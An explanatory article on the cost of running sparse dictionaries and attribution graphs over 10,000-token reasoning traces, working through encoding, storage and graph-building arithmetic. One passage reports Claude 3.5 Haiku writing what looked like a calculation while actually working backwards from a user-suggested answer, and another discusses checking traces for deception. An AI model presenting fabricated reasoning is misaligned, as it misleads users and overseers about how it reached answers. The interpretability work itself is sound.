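# The cost of running sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs over long model outputs

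## Sparse dictionaries, attribution graphs and the length of model outputs

Sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs are tools of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the inner workings of neural networks in terms people can follow. A sparse dictionary splits a language model's internal state into parts, many of which have a meaning a person can name, such as "Texas" or "metaphor". An attribution graph connects those parts to show the steps that led the model to one particular word. The first large collection of these graphs covered prompts of tens of words. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, now produce outputs hundreds of times longer, and the work of analysing them grows with their length.

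### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and it produces its output one token at a time. At each token position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which it updates layer by layer. Researchers call the list at a given layer and position an activation. Each layer has two components that read from the stream and add their results back into it. An attention component brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

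Neurons are hard to use as units of explanation because they tend to perform several unrelated functions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot dedicate a neuron to each. Sparse dictionaries are an attempt to recover the separate concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

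The simplest sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. A feature is one direction in the space of activations. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, with this encoder and decoder:

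z = BatchTopK(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The activation x is a vector of 3,584 numbers. The matrix W_enc has one row for each of 32,768 features, and multiplying x by it gives each feature a raw value for the current token. BatchTopK then keeps only the largest values, an average of k = 128 per token across a batch, and sets the rest to zero. One token may keep more features than another. A feature with a non-zero entry in the resulting vector z is an active feature. The decoder multiplies each active feature's value by that feature's direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. Both b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small, but the error never reaches zero. On held-out conversations, the ordinary per-token SAE failed to reconstruct about 16 percent of the activations' squared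 size.

Because this procedure does not assign meanings to features, researchers interpret each feature by collecting the texts on which it is most active and looking for what those texts have in common. Der and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write a description of each feature from its top 25 examples.

An SAE learns to reconstruct its own input, so it describes what a model represents at one point but not how the model computed it. A transcoder also has an encoder and a decoder, but it reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's output. Its features can then replace the MLP, and researchers can follow the computation from feature to feature.

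Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a^ℓ′ holds the feature values at layer ℓ′, the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′, summed over ℓ′ = 1, …, ℓ

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can shorten the paths in an attribution graph where a model repeats and strengthens one concept over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained layer by layer gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at the first layer. The result is much easier to read, but it may misrepresent the model, because a CLT cannot show Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other through the layers, if that happens.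 In a joint review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs generally performed better than per-layer transcoders even at equal parameter counts, though per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

### An attribution graph for one word

An attribution graph covers one prompt and one output token. Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model, wrote "Austin" after the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model might have worked out Texas as an intermediate step or memorised a similar sentence. To find out which, they traced back from the target token, "Austin", to the prompt.

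An attribution graph built with transcoders has four types of node. Input nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt, and output nodes stand for the logits of likely next tokens. Feature nodes lie between them, with a separate node for each position at which a feature is active. Error nodes stand for the part of a layer's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. They have no interpretable content and no incoming edges, so a path traced back to an error node stops there.

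The edge from a source s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between the two on this prompt. All the edges into a feature add up to its value before the activation threshold. The sum works because Ameisen and colleagues took every non-linear step out of the paths between features. The transcoder replaces the MLPs, and the researchers hold two other things fixed at the values they had on the prompt: the normalisation factors, and the attention patterns, which set how much each position draws on each earlier one.

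A full graph is too large to look at, even for ten words. Lindsey and colleagues therefore pruned the nodes and edges that contributed little to the target token, then manually grouped features with related meanings into supernodes. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features promoted "Texas" features, which together with "capital" features promoted "say Austin". "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin", so the model used both the intermediate step and a shortcut.

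Strictly, this finding is about the replacement model, which has transcoder features in place of MLPs. To test it in the original model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features. The "Texas" features weakened and the "say a capital" features hardly changed, as expected from the graph. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report the same intermediate Texas step and the same shortcut in the much smaller Gemma-2-2B.

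Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows that information moved between positions but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this limitation with a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", whose acronym the model had to finish after the prompt supplied the N. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" led to the output "DAG". "National" had minimal influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it mattered mainly by directing attention, an effect their method leaves out.

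The restriction to one target token did no harm in the Dallas case, where a single word answers the question, but many outputs have no such word. The limitations section of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists reasoning without a single "crux" token among the cases where the method gives no insight. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they gained a satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

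### From tens of words to ten thousand tokens

The Dallas prompt is short but not unusually so. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes prompts of "only tens of words" that each took a person a few hours to understand, and contrasts them with modern reasoning chains, which run to thousands of words. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the researchers had not scaled the method past about a hundred tokens, partly because of engineering limits and partly because long prompts produce more complicated graphs.

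The tools have since become easy to obtain. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announces a free library for open-weight models, and *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters is well within that range, but the length of its output is a harder problem than its size.

A reasoning trace, the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer, typically runs from hundreds to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the model. The longest typical figures are for open-weight models, with *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) giving median lengths of 5,700 to 25,400 tokens for six of them. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports an average of 6,368 tokens for its own model, less than half the length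 for the comparison models, which must therefore have used more than 12,700. *TRACE* (2026) reports shorter traces, with means from 503 tokens for gpt-oss-120b to 5,199 for QwQ-32B.

More capable models do not always produce longer reasoning traces. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reports a median trace length of 1,700 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,100 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In *Capable yet Parsimonious*, Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra wrote the shortest traces of the four closed models they compared, which fits OpenAI's report that it needs fewer reasoning tokens. But running a sparse dictionary requires access to a model's activations, and researchers outside the companies have that access only for open-weight models. Ten thousand tokens is an ordinary length for the traces these researchers can analyse.

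Output length is also hard to predict. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) reports that length varies widely between problems and between repeated runs of the same problem. It also shows that swapping the first token of the reasoning can change how long the rest runs, even with the following text held fixed. Anyone planning an analysis therefore has to allow for long runs as well as typical ones.

Ten thousand tokens is the length of a long article. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) measured 3.6 to 4.2 characters per token across 19 models, so the text comes to about 40,000 characters, or some 6,500 English words. A person can read that in half an hour, but could not read through the dictionary features active on it in that time.

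### The running example

Take an output of 10,000 tokens from a model with the dimensions of Qwen-2.5-7B, and a sparse dictionary of the size that Der and colleagues trained for it:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Output length, N | 10,000 tokens |
| Layers, L | 28 |
| Activation width | 3,584 |
| Dictionary width (features per layer) | 32,768 |
| Active features per token and layer, k | 128 |

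The example differs from the published work in two ways. First, Der and colleagues built their attribution graphs with SAEs at four layers (6, 11, 16 and 21), whereas the example assumes a dictionary at each of the 28 layers so that all of them are observed. Second, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct is a chat model, not a reasoning model. This doesn't affect the feature count, which depends only on the dimensions in the table.

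The number of active features is N × L × k. At each token, 28 layers with 128 features apiece give 3,584 active features (that this equals the activation width is a coincidence). Over the whole output:

10,000 × 28 × 128 = 35,840,000

A prompt of 20 tokens, about the scale on which researchers developed attribution graphs, gives

20 × 28 × 128 = 71,680

The analyst of the long output therefore faces about 36 million active features instead of about 72,000. This is 500 times as many, exactly matching the ratio of the lengths. Sparsity does not prevent this growth. Only one feature in 256 is active at a given layer and token, but each additional token adds another 3,584 active features.

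The number of active features depends on the dictionary. The largest CLTs of Ameisen and colleagues averaged 88 active features per token on an 18-layer research model and 235 on Claude 3.5 Haiku. At 10,000 tokens, that would be between 0.9 and 2.4 million active features, at most one-fifteenth as many as in the running example. The number still grows in proportion to length, and it counts only the graph's nodes, while even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

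### What analysts want from a long trace

How much detail an analyst needs from the 36 million values depends on the question they are trying to answer.

Researchers often want to find where something happens. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku write a rhyming couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit", and found features for the candidate rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break before that line. Altering these features at the line break changed the final word, but the same alteration at other positions had no effect. All the evidence for planning was on one token, so a method that combines neighbouring tokens could easily lose it.

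An analyst can often summarise what is present in a response without using token positions. Der and colleagues describe topic, style, persona and safety-relevant traits as properties of a whole response, and note that at least some of these signals are spread over many tokens. In one of their examples, a reply gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the correct answer is 88. A useful summary would include the facts that the reply is about numbers and that it is wrong, neither of which belongs to any one token.

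To explain why a model produced an output, an analyst needs to know how the active features affected one another as well as what they represent. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot easily compute, and told it what answer a person had reached by hand. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation. The attribution graph showed that it had started from the suggested answer and worked backwards to an intermediate value that would produce it. A list of active features would not have shown this, because it does not record which features depended on which. In a long trace, the analyst must also choose a target token to explain, and the cause may lie thousands of tokens earlier.

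The hardest task is to show that a model did not do something. Without the hint, the model stated a value for the cosine and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues could not exclude computations that their method does not detect. Some computation is always lost to error nodes. By default, the graphs also omit inactive features and the reasons for their inactivity, which makes it difficult to explain, for instance, why a model did not refuse a harmful request. These problems get worse with longer outputs, because an analyst looking for deception can stop at the first clear instance, but reporting that there was none requires checking all 10,000 tokens with a dictionary that contains a feature for deception.

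## Computing and storing features for every token

An analyst has to run 28 encoders on each of 10,000 tokens to list every active feature in the running example. This takes less than half as much arithmetic as running the model, and one GPU can finish it in a fraction of a second. Storage is the bigger problem, since the features of a trace take up more than 3,000 times as much space as its text.

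### The cost of encoding

Every entry of an encoder's matrix accounts for one multiplication and one addition, so encoding one token at one layer takes 2 × d × F operations, where d is the activation width and F the dictionary width. Over all L layers, the cost per token is

2 × d × F × L = 2 × 3,584 × 32,768 × 28 ≈ 6.6 billion operations

The same rule gives an estimate for the model's forward pass, the computation that leads from a token to the logits for the next one. Each parameter again accounts for about one multiplication and one addition. Despite its name, Qwen-2.5-7B has 7.6 billion parameters, so its forward pass costs

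2 × 7.6 billion ≈ 15.2 billion operations per token

Encoding therefore adds about 43 percent to the model's computation. This estimate leaves out the part of attention that compares each token with every earlier one, which grows with length. Over a 10,000-token trace, that part averages about 2 billion operations per token, and including it lowers the figure to 38 percent. The percentage is slightly lower for long outputs because the encoder does the same amount of work for every token.

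Sparsity does not reduce this compute, because the encoder must calculate all 32,768 raw values before BatchTopK can select the largest. SAEs, per-layer transcoders and CLTs of equal width have encoders of the same size, so the figure applies to all three.

The computation grows in proportion to dictionary width, and many published dictionaries are wider than the one in the running example. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models, including SAEs about 16,000 and 262,000 features wide at every layer and some with about a million features at selected layers. At a width of 262,144, encoding all 28 layers in the running example would take 53 billion operations per token, or about 3.5 times the forward pass. Encoding only one layer would take about 12 percent of the forward pass.

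This is little work for a modern GPU. The training estimates of Ameisen and colleagues imply that an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at half its peak speed. At that rate, the forward pass over the whole trace takes about 0.34 seconds and encoding takes another 0.13 seconds.

### Decoding and cross-layer transcoders

An analyst who only needs to know which features are active can run only the encoder. The decoder is needed to measure the reconstruction error, which attribution graphs include as error nodes, and to run a replacement model.

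In theory, decoding takes very little compute. Inactive features contribute zero, so a program can skip their columns of the decoder matrix and add up only the columns for the 128 active features. Over 28 layers this takes 2 × 128 × 3,584 × 28 operations, or about 26 million per token, which is 1/256 of the number needed for encoding.

CLTs need much larger decoders than per-layer transcoders. A feature at the first layer writes to all 28 layers, a feature at the second to 27, and so on, so a CLT has 28 × 29 / 2 = 406 decoder matrices instead of 28. Multiplying through all of them in full would take 95 billion operations per token, more than six times as many as the forward pass. The matrices would hold 48 billion parameters, which at two bytes each would not fit in the 80 GB of memory on an H100.

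Skipping inactive features reduces computation but not storage. McDougall and colleagues found that the number of operations for multi-layer dictionaries grows with the square of the number of layers when all features are processed, but only about linearly with sparse kernels, which are GPU routines that process only active features. In the running example, such kernels would cut the CLT's decoding to about 0.4 billion operations per token, far less than encoding takes. The number of parameters stays the same, and McDougall and colleagues had to spread the decoder weights over many devices.

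Fewer operations do not always take less time. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, present an open-source library for training CLTs and compare the speed of the two ways of decoding. Their sparse version looks up the decoder directions of the active features and adds them together. The number of active features below which it overtakes the dense version depends on how wide the dictionary is relative to the activation:

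| Dictionary width relative to activation width | Sparse decoding is faster below |
|---|---|
| 8 times | about 20 active features |
| 16 times | about 50 |
| 32 times | about 100 |

The dictionary in the running example is about nine times as wide as the activation and has 128 active features, well above the break-even point. If these timings carry over to its dimensions, dense decoding would be faster even though it does 256 times the arithmetic. GPUs multiply whole matrices at close to full speed, but they are idle much of the time when collecting scattered rows from memory. Draye and colleagues therefore monitor the number of active features during training and switch to sparse decoding once it falls far enough. In their CLT for Llama-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model, the number had dropped below 100 by a third of the way through training.

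### Encoding during generation or afterwards

An analyst can encode activations while the model generates text, or save the text and run the model over it later. Both methods use the same operations, but encoding during generation takes far longer.

During generation, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory for each new token. At two bytes per weight, Qwen-2.5-7B takes up about 15 GB, and the 28 encoders add another 6.6 GB. An H100 can read about 3,350 GB per second, so each token takes at least 4.5 milliseconds for the model and 2 milliseconds for the encoders. At those minimums, the encoders add 20 seconds to a 45-second run of 10,000 tokens.

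Once the text is complete, the GPU can process many positions in parallel and use each weight many times after reading it. Encoding then takes the 0.13 seconds calculated above, about 150 times less than encoding during generation. The gap is narrower on a busy server, which generates text for many users at once and reads the weights once for all of them. But encoding during generation is rarely useful unless someone wants to intervene before the model finishes.

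Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* gives measured speeds for the second approach. Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters. It modified an existing inference server, the software that runs large models efficiently, and fed it text the model had already generated. A machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. At that rate, a 10,000-token trace would take 0.7 seconds. Ten such machines can process 3 billion tokens in six hours, compared with close to a week for a simpler method on the same hardware.

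That speed includes copying and saving the activations but not encoding them. Much of the engineering went into tracking where each activation came from. To keep the GPUs busy, the server splits long texts into chunks and combines tokens from unrelated texts into one batch, so the activations from a single trace arrive in several pieces, mixed with those from other texts. The engineers recorded the source and position of every token so they could put the pieces back in order. They also moved the activations off the GPU in the background so the model didn't have to wait for each copy.

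Companies use SAEs on live traffic, but on a smaller scale than one dictionary per layer. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system deployed in 2025 that finds personal data in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Each message goes through Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs alongside the one answering the user. An encoder at layer 12 computes 32,768 features, and a classifier uses them to mark names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. The system has no decoder, and the encoder needs about 0.27 billion operations per token, less than 2 percent of the small model's forward pass.

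The system cost a tenth as much as prompting GPT-5 Mini and 1/500 as much as prompting Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. Most of the saving came from using a smaller model, and classifiers that used the raw activations were just as cheap. The SAE features improved accuracy when the classifier was trained on synthetic messages and applied to real ones.

This design would be hard to extend to long reasoning traces. In Goodfire's tests, Llama 3.1 8B processed the text in sections of 128 tokens with an overlap of 32, so its activations could not reflect anything before the current section. A section that short can hold a phone number but not an argument that depends on a step 5,000 tokens back. The features also describe how Llama 3.1 8B represents the text, which may differ from how the model that wrote the text represented it.

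### Storing features or recomputing them

An analyst who wants to return to a trace can save it in several forms. The table gives the size of each for the running example, at two bytes per number.

| Form | Calculation | One trace | A million traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | about 4 bytes × N | 40 KB | 40 GB |
| Active features only | 4 bytes × N × L × k | 143 MB | 143 TB |
| Raw activations | 2 bytes × N × L × d | 2.0 GB | 2,000 TB |
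| All features, including zeros | 2 bytes × N × L × F | 18.4 GB | 18,400 TB |

Saving only the active features takes four bytes per feature, two for its index in the dictionary and two for its value. Two bytes can distinguish 65,536 features, so a dictionary with 262,144 features would need a longer index. Also storing the zeros makes the file 128 times larger without adding information.

One trace fits on a laptop in any of these forms, but a million traces take up 2,000 terabytes as raw activations. Most research groups cannot work with that much data, but large laboratories do. Google DeepMind (2025) stored about 110,000 terabytes to produce Gemma Scope 2. Averaging reduces the volume, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained its SAEs on one averaged activation for each of 430,122 sentences.

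Storing only the active features limits later analysis to one dictionary and discards the part of each activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Raw activations work with any dictionary for the same layers. Storing the text is the most flexible option, because anyone with the model's weights can run the model on it again and recompute everything else.

Recomputing the features takes about half a second of GPU time per trace, including the forward pass and encoding, so a million traces need about 130 H100-hours. For a single analysis, that is easier to arrange than 143 TB of storage. Storing the active features makes sense for a collection that people search often, for example to find every trace in which a newly discovered feature is active. For most other purposes, it is enough to keep the text and recompute the features when needed.

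Recomputing only works if the saved record is complete, including the prompt and any hidden instructions. The record should contain the token IDs as well as the text, since the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way. Even with a complete record, small rounding differences between generation and the later pass can switch a feature on or off if its value is close to the threshold.

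Training a dictionary is different, because it may go over the same activations many times. Draye and colleagues support both approaches and found that saved activations load faster than a model can recompute them, so saving pays off after a few uses. To train their CLT on 300 million tokens from Llama-3.2-1B, they would have needed about 20 TB. They reduced this to around 4 TB by rounding each number to one byte and then applying ordinary file compression. (Elsewhere they give 3.6 as the highest compression ratio, which would leave 5.6 TB.)

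The rounding introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5 percent, not much less than the 16 percent that Der and colleagues' SAE left unexplained, although the two figures may measure error differently. This error probably does little harm in training, which averages over hundreds of millions of tokens. It is riskier for an analyst examining a single token, because rounding could make a weak feature appear or disappear. Rounding would also save less space than dropping the inactive features. At a compression ratio of 3.6, the raw activations in the running example would still take up 560 MB, four times as much as the active features.

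### Training the dictionary

Encoding takes compute for every trace, but a dictionary needs training only once. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training CLTs for two of Google's Gemma 2 models takes 210 and 3,844 H100-hours. Their estimates closely match the rule that training takes six operations per dictionary parameter per training token. The last two rows of this table come from applying that rule to the running example, with a billion training tokens.

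| Model and dictionary | Features | Training tokens | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, CLT (Draye and colleagues) | 1.0 million | 0.3 billion | 136, measured |
| Gemma 2 2B, CLT (Ameisen and colleagues) | 2 million | 1 billion | 210, estimated |
| Gemma 2 9B, CLT (Ameisen and colleagues) | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844, estimated |
| Running example, CLT | 0.9 million | 1 billion | about 170, calculated |
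| Running example, per-layer transcoders | 0.9 million | 1 billion | about 22, calculated |

The only measured figure suggests that the calculated ones are too low. Draye and colleagues trained their CLT in 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. By the same rule, one pass over their 300 million tokens should have taken about 20. Moving data may account for part of the difference. Ameisen and colleagues note that training a CLT requires more communication between GPUs than training per-layer transcoders, by a factor equal to the number of layers. Anyone planning to train a new CLT should probably allow several times the calculated GPU time.

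Training per-layer transcoders takes about an eighth as many operations as training a CLT with the same number of features. This comparison overstates the savings, because Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs need fewer features to reach the same quality. But CLTs remain rare for larger models. McDougall and colleagues trained them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, and reduced the computation by starting from dictionaries they had already trained for single layers. For the larger Gemma 3 models, their multi-layer dictionaries cover only four layers.

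Even at the optimistic figure of 170 H100-hours, training a dictionary takes as much GPU time as encoding about 1.3 million traces, including the forward pass. Training is therefore the largest use of compute for most projects, and reusing a published dictionary would save nearly all of that compute. Reuse depends on how well dictionaries trained on ordinary text work on reasoning traces.

### Dictionaries for reasoning traces

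Researchers who study reasoning models have often trained new dictionaries. In *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, Goodfire announced the release of SAEs for DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, one for general reasoning and one for mathematics. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) used all of OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of R1's traces on mathematics, science and code. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 65,536 features on 108 million tokens from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model that was trained to reason on R1's outputs and has the same dimensions as the running example.

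Some evidence suggests that less training would be enough. McDougall and colleagues adapted their SAEs from ordinary text to chat by continuing to train them on responses that the chat models had written. They cite earlier work at Google DeepMind, which found that most features carry over and that reconstruction remains good. A reasoning trace is further from ordinary text than a chat response, but the same approach should still take less compute than training new SAEs from scratch.

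Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, compared the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model it was made from. They trained transcoders to reproduce only the difference between the two models' MLPs. Replacing the reasoning model's MLPs with those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B changed its most likely next token at 28.5 percent of positions. Adding transcoders with an average of 0.1 active features per token and layer reduced this to 13.6 percent, and with 10 active features it fell to 9.2 percent. Transcoders that imitate a whole MLP typically use 20 to 200 active features per token and layer.

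The change from reasoning training therefore seems small compared with what the model already did. Hu and colleagues used a language model to sort the new features, and it classed only 8.6 percent as directly related to reasoning behaviour. It put 48 percent under general language and 37 percent under technical subjects such as mathematics and code. A dictionary trained on the original model may cover most of what happens in a trace, but it would miss the features that set a reasoning model apart, which are often the ones an analyst is looking for.

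Length could cause more trouble than subject matter. Cheng and colleagues trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and McDougall and colleagues evaluated their SAEs on sequences of the same length, a tenth of the trace in the running example. Results from such short sequences may not hold for long ones. Goodfire's work with Rakuten showed that activations grow as the context gets longer, and that classifiers trained on them can have trouble generalising unless something controls for length. A dictionary with fixed thresholds is likely to have a similar problem, since larger activations push more raw values over the threshold. The number of active features could then rise over a trace for reasons unrelated to its content.

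Anyone with a dictionary can test this by encoding and decoding a sample of traces and plotting the reconstruction error and the number of active features against token position. A hundred traces of 10,000 tokens each would take about a minute on one H100. If the error rises with position, training on longer sequences may correct it, and retraining per-layer dictionaries takes little compute. By the rule above, training on 380 million tokens, the amount Hu and colleagues used, would take about 8 H100-hours.

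The test has to use the kind of text the analyst wants to study, because a dictionary can reconstruct a narrow set of texts very well and still be of little use on others. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) trained SAEs for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on spatial reasoning tasks, with at most 420,000 tokens per language. The SAEs accounted for more than 99.6 percent of the variance on one of these tasks, far more than general-purpose dictionaries usually do, but the squared error was almost six times as large in Chinese as in English.

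Features also may not mean what their descriptions suggest, even when reconstruction is good. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to explain why. In the model, an activation from a reasoning trace is the sum of a fixed cue, such as repeated use of "wait", and a component that varies over many dimensions. Pressure towards sparsity favours the cue because a single feature can capture it, while the varying component would need many. A search for features that are more active on reasoning text than on other text is therefore likely to find a feature for "wait". Training on more traces does not remove this bias, because the cue is common in them too.

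For analysts who mainly want to know what reasoning training changed, the transcoders of Hu and colleagues need much less compute and storage than a full dictionary. They have 8,192 features per layer, so encoding takes about 11 percent of the compute of the forward pass. At 1.4 active features per token and layer, the setting Hu and colleagues studied most closely, a 10,000-token trace has about 392,000 active features, which fit into 1.6 MB, compared with 36 million active features for the full dictionary. The transcoders have also worked at the necessary length. With them in place, the model wrote coherent responses to AIME problems that averaged around 13,000 tokens, as long as those of the reasoning model. However, the transcoders don't capture what the original model could already do. If it had learned to multiply before its reasoning training, the multiplications in a trace may not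 show up in the features.

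## Why attribution graphs grow faster than the text

The work of encoding grows in proportion to length, so a 10,000-token trace takes about 500 times as much as a 20-token prompt. An attribution graph grows faster because it records how features affect one another, and the number of feature pairs grows with the square of the length. The long trace has 500 times as many active features, and therefore 250,000 times as many possible edges. Storing the full graph for a single word at the end of the trace would take about 2,600 TB, more than the raw activations of a million traces.

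Software for building these graphs avoids the problem by computing only a small part of each graph. This makes it practical to analyze long texts, but the analyst has to judge whether the omitted part matters.

### How the algorithm builds a graph

The method of Ameisen and colleagues has six steps:

1. Run the model on the whole text and record the active features, the dictionary's errors, the attention patterns and the normalisation factors.
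2. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the recorded values.
3. Pick a target node, which is either a feature or a possible output token, and run one backward pass from it.
4. Use the result to fill in one row of the edge matrix, which has an entry for every possible source. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other target node.
5. Calculate how much each node influences the target token along all paths through the graph.
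6. Prune the nodes and edges with little influence.

A backward pass works from the model's later layers to its earlier ones and calculates derivatives, which here measure how much the target node changes for a small change in the residual stream at any earlier layer and position. One pass covers every source of that target, so the algorithm needs one pass per target rather than one per edge.

The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

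A(s→t) = a_s × Σ W_dec(s, ℓ)ᵀ J(c_s, ℓ → c_t, ℓ_t) W_enc(t), summed over ℓ = ℓ_s, …, ℓ_t − 1

where ℓ_s and ℓ_t are the layers of the two features and c_s and c_t are their positions in the text. The factors are:

- a_s is the activation of the source feature.
- W_dec(s, ℓ) is the direction that the source adds to the residual stream at layer ℓ. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so the formula adds up its effects. With per-layer transcoders, the sum has only one term.
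- J is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. It describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's position reaches the target's position. The change can stay at its own position or move to a later one through an attention head, whose pattern is fixed. It cannot pass through an MLP, because the transcoder features already stand in for the MLPs.
- W_enc(t) is the direction that the target's encoder reads.

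The edge weight measures how much the source's output contributes to the target's input. In the running example, J would have 3,584 × 3,584 entries for every pair of positions and layers, but the algorithm never computes it in full. The backward pass starts from W_enc(t) and produces only the product of J and W_enc(t), which is a list of 3,584 numbers for each earlier position and layer. The edge weight is the dot product of the list at the source's position and layer with the source's decoder direction, multiplied by the source's activation.

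### How the cost grows with length

The compute needed to build an attribution graph grows at least with N², where N is the length of the text. Ameisen and colleagues describe this compute as linear in the number of active features, since each feature node needs one backward pass. Doubling the length of the text doubles both the number of passes and the work per pass.

A backward pass through the frozen model takes fewer operations than an ordinary forward pass, so the forward pass gives a safe upper limit. For the running example, that is 15.2 billion operations per token, or 1.52 × 10¹⁴ for the trace. With one backward pass for each of 35.84 million active features, the limit for the whole graph is

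35.84 million × 1.52 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5.4 × 10²¹ operations

The edge matrix has a row and a column for each of the 35.84 million active features, so its number of entries is the square of that, or 1.3 × 10¹⁵. Tokens, errors and outputs add less than 1 percent to the number of nodes.

| Quantity | Growth | 20 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features and backward passes | N | 71,680 | 35.8 million |
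| Entries in the edge matrix | N² | 5.1 × 10⁹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Size at two bytes per entry | N² | 10 GB | 2,600 TB |
| Operations, upper limit | at least N² | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 5.4 × 10²¹ |
| Time on one H100, upper limit | at least N² | 44 seconds | 126 days |

At the upper limit, one graph would take about 3,000 H100-hours, 18 times the compute calculated for training a CLT for the same model. Graphing even short texts takes a lot of compute when there are many of them. Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on only 260 prompts for this reason.

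The actual number of operations is much lower than the limit, mainly because the backward pass skips most of the model. It skips the MLPs, which hold about three quarters of Qwen-2.5-7B's parameters, and the matrices that produce the attention patterns. The remaining attention matrices take about 0.8 billion operations per token, and moving information between positions takes another 1 billion.

A target can also receive edges only from earlier layers, at its own position or earlier ones. The average pass therefore covers half the layers and half the text. Together, these reductions cut the total to about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, or three days on one H100. They also cut the stored matrix to a quarter of its full size, which is still 620 TB.

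To reach this speed, a program needs quick access to the frozen attention patterns. At 10,000 tokens they take up 78 GB, nearly all of an H100's memory. Instead of storing them all, the program could recompute them layer by layer and share the result among many backward passes.

The computation that moves information between positions grows with N² in each pass and with N³ over the whole graph. At 10,000 tokens, it makes up almost half of the operations. A trace twice as long would take about six times as many operations.

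A sparser dictionary would help more than any of these savings, at least for storage, because the matrix grows with the square of the number of active features. At the sparsity of the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the matrix would have 5.5 × 10¹² entries, about 230 times fewer than in the running example.

Making the dictionary as sparse as possible harms the graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared training a sparser dictionary with pruning more heavily as ways to get a small graph, and found that a mixture of the two works best. They recommend using a dictionary with five to ten times as many active features as the analyst wants in the final graph, then pruning the rest.

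### Explaining every output token

An attribution graph treats all earlier tokens as given, including those the model wrote. If an analyst traces the final answer back to a number that the model wrote 4,000 tokens earlier, the path ends at that number. Explaining where the number came from requires another graph, with the number as the target token. A full account of a reasoning trace could therefore need a graph for every token.

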